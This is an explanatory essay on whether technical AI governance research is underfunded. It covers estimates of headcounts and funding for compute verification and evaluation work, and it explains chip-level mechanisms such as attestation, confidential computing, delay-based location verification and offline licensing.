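# Underinvestment in technical governance research: compute verification, hardware mechanisms and evaluation science

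## The claim and the background it needs

Technical AI governance is the technical analysis and tools that help people make, apply and enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI). It includes methods for checking what the AI chips in a data centre have computed, features inside chips that report or limit how the chips are used, and tests of what an AI model can do. Many researchers and funders in AI policy believe the field has too few people and too little money for what governments may later ask of it. That belief rests on several claims, some easier to support than others.

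Rival states could use these tools to check whether each is keeping an agreement. Suppose two states, each worried about the other's next AI model, agree to cap the computation used to train any one model. Both own large data centres, which look much the same from outside whether their chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Neither state wants foreign inspectors to steal its models. If only one keeps to the cap, it falls behind in a technology with military uses and may be no safer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, expect that states may refuse to limit themselves under these conditions.

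*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development as a game between a leading and a following country. Cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other has less time to respond. In one worked example, the pause can hold through month 18.9, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism by which cheaper monitoring can prolong an agreement is more general.

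### Compute, and why rules attach to it

A cap of this kind applies to *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much work went into a model, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or a group of chips works. An agreement could set its threshold in either, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, allows for both. Multiplication connects them:

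total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That total is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. It is below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. A thousand of the same chips would reach the same total in 900 days. An inspector who knows only how many chips a state owns therefore cannot tell whether it kept to a cap on training compute.

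Knowing that chips are busy does little to show whether they are being used for training. Training is the phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and it takes more computation than any other single step. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as to answer a question or write code. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but users ask for so many that inference takes up most AI compute, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A cap on training would leave many large data centres operating lawfully, and because the same chips can often do both jobs, their owners could switch some of them to training.

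Even so, compute is easier to govern than the other things that go into a model, namely data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons:

- Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with power and cooling on an industrial scale, and the buildings show up in satellite images.
- It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. An algorithm is anyone's to copy once its inventors publish it, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA method of encryption.
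- It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory, while nobody has a comparable measure of talent.
- Few firms supply it. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from 2025. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only one firm, ASML, builds.

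Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none.

They also give reasons for caution. A state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and seeing a data centre is not enough to tell what runs inside it. Training spread across many small sites would be harder to spot. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed FLOP threshold lets through stronger models over time. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, because some small, specialised models may do serious harm.

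### The field and its open problems

Compute is one part of technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can identify where a rule is needed, for example by showing that advances in video generation could make deepfakes more convincing. It can also show decision-makers which of several possible rules would work and provide the tools to enforce the one they choose. Research that makes AI systems safer falls outside the definition unless it also supports governance.

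Reuel and colleagues sort the field by *targets*, the things a rule may apply to, and *capacities*, the things people need to be able to do. The targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The table gives one open problem for each of the six capacities.

| Capacity | Meaning | One open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what AI systems can do and how they affect society | When a model shows no dangerous ability in a test, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. |
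| Access | Letting outsiders study a system at an acceptable cost to privacy | Auditors who see only a model's outputs may miss its flaws, while fuller access raises the risk of theft. Researchers have yet to map what the settings in between would allow. |
| Verification | Checking claims about AI systems and their development | A developer may need to prove which chips trained a model, and for how long, without exposing data or trade secrets. |
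| Security | Protecting models, data and chips from theft and tampering | A sealed case that reacts to intrusion must still let out the heat of a top AI chip and let through its very fast data connections. |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into technical requirements | Regulators who set a threshold in FLOP must decide whether compute spent on auxiliary processes counts towards the total. |
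| Ecosystem monitoring | Tracking how AI, its uses and its effects develop | Forecasters need to work out how new kinds of AI hardware would change the prospects for governing compute. |

Reuel and colleagues wrote the catalogue, which has 101 example questions, for technical researchers and research funders. An attached policy brief recommends open calls for funding and in-house research beyond evaluations at government AI safety institutes. The catalogue is weaker evidence of underinvestment than its length suggests. It grew out of literature searches, a focus group of five experts, and further discussions with more than thirty researchers and practitioners. Reuel and colleagues did not count how many people work on each problem or what they spend, and they do not claim that solutions are feasible.

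As part of their method, Reuel and colleagues ran a search that comes close to measuring the field's size. They searched Google Scholar and the paper repository SSRN for titles and abstracts that combined "technical" with terms for AI and for governance or regulation, and found nothing. The label probably explains this more than a lack of research does, because their catalogue cites a good deal of earlier work in cryptography, hardware security and machine learning that bears on the same problems under other names. Anyone counting the field's researchers has to decide how much of that work to include.

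A comparison of laws with the tools they presuppose offers a different kind of evidence. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a conference paper on the need for technical research and talent in AI governance, examined the EU's AI Act, two US policy documents and two Chinese regulations. They asked whether existing methods could meet the requirements in these texts, and often the answer was no:

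- On compute, both the EU and the US wanted developers to notify the authorities of large training runs, yet in 2024 there was no method to verify whether someone was training a large model.
- On models, several jurisdictions required evaluations, but for a wide range of risks no evaluation existed.
- On data, governments demanded protection of privacy, and developers had no robust way to stop a language model from revealing personal information under attack.

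Reuel, Soder and colleagues conclude that machine learning researchers should work on the missing tools. They also want researchers to work more closely with policymakers, because governing institutions lack the technical staff to set priorities, turn them into workable rules and enforce them. They add that poorly designed rules, for example on registration or approval, may fail to make AI systems safer while burdening research and favouring the large companies that can most easily comply.

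The comparison is good evidence that rules had advanced further than tools by 2024, but it is weaker evidence of why. A tool may be missing because nobody has worked on it or because the problem is very hard, and adding staff is a reliable fix only in the first case.

### Checking a party that may cheat

The difference between neglect and difficulty matters most for verification, because the tools have to work against someone who is trying to defeat them. In terms the field borrows from computer security, the *prover* is the party whose conduct is in question, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. Each of the two states in the example would be both prover and verifier, much as the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals. They could also appoint a third party to verify, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Compute verification means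 checking what an untrusted prover's AI chips have been doing, without learning the prover's secrets.

The framework of Baker and colleagues starts from declarations. The prover reports, in confidence, which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has done with them. The verifier first checks whether the prover did the work it declared and whether that work complies with the rules. It then looks for undeclared use on both reported and hidden clusters. A state that wanted to exceed the cap would therefore have four options. It could understate the FLOP in a declared training run, declare the run honestly and hope that nobody notices the breach, train in secret on chips that it has reported as serving customers, or build a data centre and never report it.

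If the verifier can rule out all four, no large use of compute has broken the rules. "Large" means thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, so the framework may not cover small models or small-scale use of powerful ones.

A rational cheat picks the route with the least risk of discovery. The chance of catching it is therefore roughly the chance offered by the weakest of the four checks:

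P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

If three checks each catch 95% of violations and a fourth catches 20%, the whole system catches about 20%. How funders divide their money therefore matters as well as how much they give, because improving a strong check adds almost nothing to the overall detection rate while another check stays weak. The formula does not account for a prover who spreads small violations over several routes, which stricter thresholds could partly address.

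Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which, in its full form, could cover all four checks:

- On-chip security features would make the prover's own chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis.
- Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, so that the verifier could look for discrepancies with the declared work.
- Analog sensors would record quantities such as power use, to test whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place.
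- Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe way, and a reason, to report violations.
- Interviewers would question staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers.
- National intelligence agencies would gather evidence by their own means, including human sources and intercepted signals.

The layers that rely on people need no new or complex technology, so states could set them up fairly soon. It is unclear how well they would work, because much depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues judge that a prover could probably get round the chips, taps and sensors until research and development has made substantial progress. They are hopeful about that progress because, after a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they could outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they had identified. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test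 many of these technologies. Experts also disagree widely about hardware-enabled verification between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years to total impossibility.

### The argument in four premises

Underinvestment, in the sense that matters to funders, means that one more person or dollar would do more good in technical governance research than in its present use. Neither a long list of unsolved problems nor a small headcount is enough to show this. The argument needs four premises, all of which must be true.

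1. *Few people and little money are at work.* Counts of full-time staff and of grants can test this, and one count puts the number of verification researchers at about 50. The premise would weaken if chip makers or governments turned out to be doing much of the same work in private.

2. *The tools are not ready.* A tool is ready if it works on the hardware that data centres actually use and has withstood attack by a skilled, well-funded opponent. Evidence that several tools already meet this standard, and between them cover all four checks, would refute the premise for compute verification. For evaluations, the corresponding question is whether regulators can rely on the results.

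3. *More work would make them ready.* This is a prediction, and so the hardest of the four to test. Relevant evidence includes what earlier funding produced and whether the remaining obstacles look like engineering or like limits of principle. Timing matters too, since a tool that arrives after the decisions it was meant to inform has lost much of its value. If the pessimists whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted are right, the premise is false for hardware-enabled verification between states, however much anyone spends.

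4. *Governments need the tools and would use them without doing more harm than good.* Need is doubtful if whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would suffice, or if no government intends to adopt rules that require verification. Use shows in what governments write into law, pay for and install. Harm is a real possibility: Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. Research can also help the wrong side, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. The premise holds only if safeguards keep such harms smaller than the benefits of rules that governments can check.

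## What counts as underinvestment, and what the numbers show

People who say that technical governance research is underfunded may mean that it gets a small share of the people and money in AI safety, that it has less than the job requires given how soon governments could need the results, or that the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. The first two claims alone are not enough for a funder to decide where to put money.

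### Share, shortfall and return

A small share of the AI safety workforce is weak evidence of underinvestment, because problems differ greatly in how many people they need. One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post that estimates how many people work on AI safety, thought the totals looked puny next to the number working on climate change. Someone replied that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 workers and the law of universal gravitation took one. Similarly, 5% of the safety workforce could be enough for verification, or even half could be far too few.

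A *shortfall* is the gap between what a field has and what its task requires by a certain date. Suppose that working verification tools would take 300 person-years of engineering, and that governments will want them in three years. Fifty people can supply 150 person-years in that time, so the field is half the size it should be. Extra hiring may still not help. If the tools are useless until they are complete, and funders can only raise the number of engineers to 60, the ten new ones will make no difference by the deadline. Money could also fail to help if new staff need years of training, or if progress has to wait for the next generation of chips. A field on course to meet its deadline, on the other hand, may still be the best place for another engineer if finishing six months early would be very valuable.

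The *return* on the next dollar takes these complications into account, at the price of being harder to measure. A simple model assumes that benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, so that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount. The reasoning is that the first researchers take up the most promising problems and later ones achieve less per head. Let R stand for spending, and k for how much the field's problems matter and how well they respond to work. Then

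benefit = k × ln R

and the next dollar adds

k / R

The next dollar therefore returns ten times as much in a field with $20 million as in one with $200 million, if k is the same for both. An extra $1 million adds about 0.049k to the small field and about 0.005k to the large one.

Two fields rarely have the same k. If the larger field's problems matter twice as much and respond five times as well to work, its k is ten times higher, and the small field loses its advantage. Budgets and head counts measure only R. The value of k depends on whether more work would make the tools ready and whether governments would use them. If the pessimists are right, k is close to zero for hardware-enabled verification between states.

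The model also assumes that a small sum buys a small amount of progress, which is false if the work has a minimum scale. Verification researchers need AI hardware to test their designs on. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that a single state-of-the-art AI server costs up to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system over $3 million. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

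Suppose a field achieves nothing until it has $30 million, and that its benefit beyond that point is k × ln(R/30), with R in millions of dollars. A field with $20 million gains nothing from a grant of $5 million. A grant of $20 million would take it to $40 million and add 0.29k, about three times what the same grant would add to a field that already has $200 million. With these invented numbers, a grant does more good in the small field than in the large one only if it exceeds roughly $12 million. A funder who considered modest projects one at a time could be right to reject every one and still miss a good investment, because the projects would have been worth funding together.

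### Counting the people

The figure of about 50 verification researchers comes from an August 2026 IFP report on AI systems that automate AI research. IFP wrote that "by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people" worldwide were working on technical AI verification. It did not describe these measures or name the people, so readers cannot tell whether they all work on verification full time or whether the figure includes engineers at chip companies. IFP has some reason to prefer a low estimate, because it uses the number to argue for a large public programme of verification research, but the word "optimistic" suggests that it chose a high one. The figure is best taken as an informed guess at the order of magnitude.

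*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in an estimate for 2022. Its author listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and then guessed the number of FTEs in each, a step the author calls intuitive. The author also found over 300 researchers on Google Scholar who list AI governance as an interest, compared with 45 in 2022.

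The post's figures are slightly inconsistent. The technical table gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629, of which 604 belong to organisations that were still active in 2025. The non-technical table lists 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, while the text gives 49 and 500. These discrepancies matter less than the post's categories, which include interpretability, evaluations, AI control and several other topics, but not technical governance or verification.

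Several groups that work on verification are therefore missing or hard to find:

- RAND, where Baker and several colleagues work on verification, does not appear in either table.
- Lucid Computing is also absent. It builds computing clusters that produce cryptographic evidence of how and where an AI workload ran, according to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from a research training programme.
- Amodo, a company that was hiring engineers for verification prototypes in 2026, is absent too.
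- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appears among the technical organisations as having closed in 2024, and among the non-technical ones as an advocacy group with five FTEs. Yet it has a Technical Governance Team, whose members include Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that proposes equipment for checking data centres.

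IFP's 50 is 4.5% of the post's 1,100. This is a ratio between two estimates rather than a true share, since some of the 50 work at organisations that the 1,100 leaves out. The 1,100 could also be too low or too high. One commenter noted that the author had always revised past years' figures upward, and suggested that the technical count might be 50% to 100% too low. Another, on a second copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, said the non-technical count was probably too high. This commenter works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the post lists at 25 FTEs, and thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of highly advanced AI.

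Workshop attendance is another way to estimate the field's size. In 2026 about 40 people met in Berkeley for several days to plan how rival states could verify an agreement on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, initiated the meeting, and participants included independent researchers and staff of companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. On 17 May 2026 over 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day workshop in San Francisco on the assurance and verification of AI development (AViD), run by the nonprofit FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, covers talks on international agreements, audits in which neither side sees the other's secrets, and ways for a company to prove which version of a model is answering its customers.

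Most of the difference between 40 and 100 probably comes from this wider scope. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), the event's page, mentions participants from machine learning, cryptography, systems and hardware security. A cryptographer who finds a faster way to prove that a particular model produced a given answer may have no interest in arms control, but a treaty inspector could still use the result. Counting everyone whose work is useful, rather than only people working on treaties, would add this cryptographer and many others who were not at either event.

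Attendance is also a poor measure of employment. Some AViD attendees were funders, and others may have come out of curiosity, since the workshop ran alongside a major computer security conference. Many people in the field will have missed one or both events, and an unknown number attended both, so the two figures cannot be added to estimate the field's size. The table shows how much the ratio depends on the figures chosen.

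| People counted as working on verification | Size of the AI safety field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (attendance in Berkeley) | 1,100 | 3.6% |
| 50 (IFP's figure) | 1,100 | 4.5% |
| 50 (IFP's figure) | 1,700, if the true technical count is twice the estimate | 2.9% |
| 100 (attendance at AViD) | 1,100 | 9.1% |

Verification is a small field on any of these choices, which supports the claim about share. But they all leave out most of the relevant work at chip makers and cloud companies. Modern processors and some AI chips already come with confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area of the chip and lets others check what is running there. Companies developed these features for commercial reasons. The engineers who work on them could easily number more than 50, but are unlikely to describe themselves as verification researchers.

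The post does have a category for evaluation, with 100 FTEs: 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 31 people at the US nonprofit METR and 19 at Apollo Research. This total is about a sixth of the active technical total and twice IFP's figure for verification. It too is likely to be low, because it leaves out RAND's evaluators and people who test models inside AI companies.

### Money for evaluation

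METR's funding shows how quickly money for evaluation has grown. METR tests how far AI systems can act on their own. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and RAND. RAND (2024) expected the project to produce tools that any leading AI developer could use to test its systems before release. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in all. By 14 August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

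The $71 million is nearly five times what METR had suggested for those three lines of work. The comparison is inexact because donors may pay out their commitments over several years and METR also plans other work, such as investigating AI incidents. Still, money no longer seems to be METR's main constraint. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees at the time, only slightly more than the growth analysis's figure for 2025, and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

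Paying that top salary to all 35 would cost METR about $17.6 million a year, so $71 million would last four years. Computing could be another large expense, but AI companies give METR significant free access to their models. METR accepts no money from these companies, nor donations from employees of the leading ones. An extra dollar given to METR today is therefore probably worth less than the simple model implies, at least until more people can do the work. Spending it on training evaluators might do more.

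METR's position is a poor guide to that of smaller groups, which cannot offer such salaries. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to a FAR.AI team that writes tests of whether models manipulate people, and a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for six months of similar work. Together the grants equal about 1% of METR's new commitments. The tests are for the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Founders Pledge judges that the office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards on its own and that the nonprofits helping it need money soon. It was seeking donations when it wrote this, but METR's success in raising money does not rebut its argument, which concerns a particular regulator facing a deadline.

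Industry has also contributed, in forms that are hard to compare with grants. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several awards for evaluations, including tests of AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Nvidia has promised British researchers $250 million in computing resources over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*). Computing resources cannot pay salaries, so they do little for an organisation whose main difficulty is hiring.

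Governments employ evaluators too. The growth analysis estimates that in 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had 10 FTEs, the European AI Office had 50 and the UK AI Security Institute had 75, of whom 50 were technical and 25 worked on governance. These figures are all guesses, and the method probably works less well for government bodies, which may not list their staff online, than for small nonprofits. The figures also include people with many duties besides testing models. They may be good enough to suggest that CAISI was the smallest of the three, but not to show by how much.

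IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and has proposed a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another US think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. If the guess of 10 FTEs were right, IFP's plan would expand the staff 18-fold. These proposals bear on whether there is a shortfall because they reflect what two think tanks believe the job requires, but they don't establish what the last dollar of the $84 million would achieve. METR's experience is a reason to doubt that it would achieve much, since CAISI would be looking for some of the same scarce people, probably at lower salaries.

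Public and private budgets also overlap. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to assist the European AI Office. Adding up every organisation's budget would therefore count some of the money twice.

### Money for verification

The sums offered for verification are smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, offered between $2 million and $10 million in total through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which was open until June 2025. The request covered features that make AI chips report or limit their own use. Longview wanted to fund prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, attempts to break existing security features, and conferences.

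The call also raised the possibility of a new organisation to develop a secure, adaptable device for enforcing rules on a chip. Longview Philanthropy considered starting it with $2 million to $10 million and hoped for working devices within two to three years, though it acknowledged that the design would take many person-years to build and secure. A $10 million grant would have used the call's entire budget. Longview evidently saw more worthwhile projects than it could fund, although the same is true of most funders.

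If IFP's head count is roughly right, a good deal of the field's money comes from sources other than Longview, such as the general budgets of think tanks, universities and companies. IFP's plan for CAISI works out at about $457,000 per employee per year. At that rate, 50 verification researchers would cost about $23 million a year, and at half that rate they would cost over $11 million. On that head count, the field's annual spending is probably not far from the $20 million in the worked example above.

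Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, might be one of those sources, but its published calls do not show how much it gives. In 2025, under its former name, it set aside roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, with substantially more available if good applications came in. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, listed technical governance as one of six subject areas but gave no total. The funder said it usually starts with $200,000 to $2 million a year for a new project or organisation, and expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026.

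The $40 million call for technical safety research was four times the size of Longview's $10 million, but it covered 21 research areas, according to a notice from Open Philanthropy. That is an average of about $1.9 million per area, and Longview offered at least that much for hardware mechanisms alone. Whether verification looks underfunded therefore depends on whether it is compared with all of technical safety or with a single topic within it, such as jailbreaks. Comparing shares of funding cannot settle which comparison is right. Comparing returns would avoid the problem, because what the next grant would achieve does not depend on how the funder categorizes it.

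Some later grants are relevant to verification but not labelled as such. The research nonprofit Epoch AI lists on its *Support us* page $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, which could help reveal facilities that a state has failed to declare. Epoch AI received another $22.7 million in October 2026, but as general support. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), but only some of its work concerns verification. Counting all of this as verification money would more than double any estimate based on calls like Longview's, while leaving all of it out would understate what the field receives.

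By mid-2026 there were more openings for newcomers. The organisers of AViD offered quick research grants, Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations working on these problems, and Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were all hiring. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo welcomes the prospect of many more teams. Amodo has a business interest in the field, but a firm worried about competing for a fixed pool of money might be less keen on rivals.

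Private spending is the largest unknown. IFP expects future tools to build on Nvidia's existing confidential computing system, and Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Both companies have reasons to fund this work without an arms-control agreement, since customers want their data kept safe and developers want to know if someone has tampered with their models. R should therefore include the private spending that counts as verification research, as well as the philanthropic total. Not all of it counts, because a feature that protects a customer from hackers may be little use against a state that owns the chip.

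The total could also grow soon. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Most of that would presumably go to other causes, but a thousandth of it would be $40 million a year, which might well triple what verification researchers now have. In the logarithmic model, tripling R cuts the return on the next dollar to a third. Money is therefore worth more before such an increase than after it, especially if it is spent training people whom later donors will want to hire.

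### Why evaluation and verification need separate verdicts

Evaluation has at least twice as many people as verification. The funding gap appears wider, since METR's commitments over six months were about seven times the most that Longview offered for hardware mechanisms. If k were the same for both fields, the next unit of effort would be worth at least twice as much in verification based on the number of people, and about seven times as much based on funding. Both multiples are rough because each compares only part of one field with part of the other.

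There is also no reason to think that k is the same for evaluation and verification. Evaluators' work already has users, including AI companies and the European AI Office, so it can affect decisions this year. Much of the value of verification depends on agreements that states have yet to make. Verification could be far more valuable than evaluation if states make those agreements, but worth little if they don't.

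Evaluation and verification also seem to be short of different things. METR has money but cannot find enough people, so larger grants to leading evaluators may mostly raise salaries, although smaller groups and the European AI Office could still use modest sums. Verification appears short of both money and people, and may need a few large grants for hardware and testing more than many small ones. If a funder combined the two fields into a single budget for technical governance, METR's $71 million would make the whole field look well funded, even if none of it went to verification.

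## Mechanisms built into AI chips

The commercial security features in today's chips give verification researchers a starting point. For example, a bank that rents recent Nvidia AI chips from a cloud company can get cryptographic evidence that the cloud company's staff cannot read the bank's data. Arms-control inspectors would need similar evidence from chips whose owner can take the hardware apart.

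### Secure boot and attestation

The manufacturer fixes a private cryptographic key in each chip, and no software should be able to read it. The key produces signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check but not forge. The designer certifies that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

In *secure boot*, a chip that powers on first runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the designer's signature on the next piece of software and loads it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, up to the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. If an owner alters the firmware, its signature no longer matches and the chip will not load it.

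Secure boot happens inside the chip, where a verifier cannot see it. *Attestation* gives the verifier a signed report of the result:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the firmware and settings it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the designer's certificate, then compares the hash with those of approved firmware.

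The random number stops the owner from resending an old report. If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a genuine chip loaded approved firmware, but not whether the firmware has a security flaw or what the chip computed afterward.

### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, this evidence covers not only the firmware but also the program a customer runs in the chip's protected area. The hardware also encrypts data entering and leaving this area. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers Nvidia's version the most relevant to AI governance because the protected area is on the AI chip itself.

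A developer could use confidential computing to prove facts about a model without revealing its weights or training data. Ansari gives three examples: that a particular safety test ran and produced a given result, that training did not use a prohibited dataset, and that training compute stayed below a threshold. The safety test is the easiest to prove because it is a single program run on known chips. The other two depend on everything the developer did, and accurate records from ten thousand chips cannot rule out more training on other chips. Confidential computing is therefore better suited to checking declared compute than to finding undeclared compute.

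Large training runs also need thousands of chips to work together. Citing an earlier paper by James Petrie and colleagues, Ansari reports that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support several chips at once, but Nvidia now advertises encrypted links between its newer Blackwell chips. Even so, a verifier would need a complete and consistent record from the whole cluster, which is harder to produce than a report from each chip.

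Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust several parties. The chip's designer could sign firmware that produces false reports. The manufacturer could copy keys or add a hidden flaw to every chip it makes. Whoever keeps the keys that certify chips and firmware could lose them to a thief or hand them over under government pressure. This is awkward for rival states, because a Chinese verifier would have to trust keys held by Nvidia, an American company, and an American verifier would have the same difficulty with Chinese chips.

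Petrie and colleagues recommend using open-source designs for the security processor, so that both sides can examine them. This makes the designer easier to trust, but both sides still need to know that the factory built the published design.

Researchers have also repeatedly got round the protections of SGX, a secure area on Intel's ordinary processors, in some cases by observing side effects of its calculations or causing faults in them. Designers of confidential computing generally do not aim to stop sophisticated physical attacks, because cloud customers worry mainly about other customers and the provider's software. A state that owns its data centres, however, would have years of physical access to the chips.

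### Location verification

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total compute. If chips had a built-in way to verify their location, officials would notice sooner when some went missing.

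GPS is a poor choice for this, because equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals and reception inside a data centre may be unreliable. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours a method based on delays:

1. A *landmark server*, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
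3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is well over 1,000 km away. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so if the server were there, a chip that replied as quickly could still be in southern China.

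The owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai cannot appear to be near the server in Singapore. A relay in Singapore does not help, because the challenge must still travel to Shanghai to be signed with the key held on the chip. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the key and sign replies with it in Singapore, so the location check is only as secure as the chip's protection of its key.

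The bound is often loose because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. A chip 300 km away might take 8 milliseconds to reply, so the server could place it only within 800 km. Several servers can narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap. IAPS gives a precision of about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions.

A verifier can get tighter estimates by assuming typical internet delays, but an owner with private, uncongested fibre could then make a chip seem closer than it is. Radio signals also travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the 5-millisecond bound from 500 km to 750 km. Against a well-equipped state, the verifier would have to accept the larger figure.

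IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The technology already exists on some chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated it on the H100 for AI security purposes.

A chip that never replies is a harder problem, because a smuggler may be keeping it offline or it may just be in a warehouse. The verifier needs a registry of the chips that should reply and someone to investigate those that don't. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

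Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that owners could route location pings through proxies or disable them. The proxy objection is weak against a delay check with signed replies, since a proxy only makes the chip look further away. The point about disabling pings is stronger, as is Hoefer's observation that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, with the same location in either case.

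### Offline licensing

Attestation and location checks report on a chip, while *offline licensing* can limit what it does. The chip needs a signed licence to run at full speed:

1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority with the chip's identity.
2. The authority signs a licence that contains both, along with an allowance of computation or time.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its hardware, then counts down the allowance as it works.
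4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

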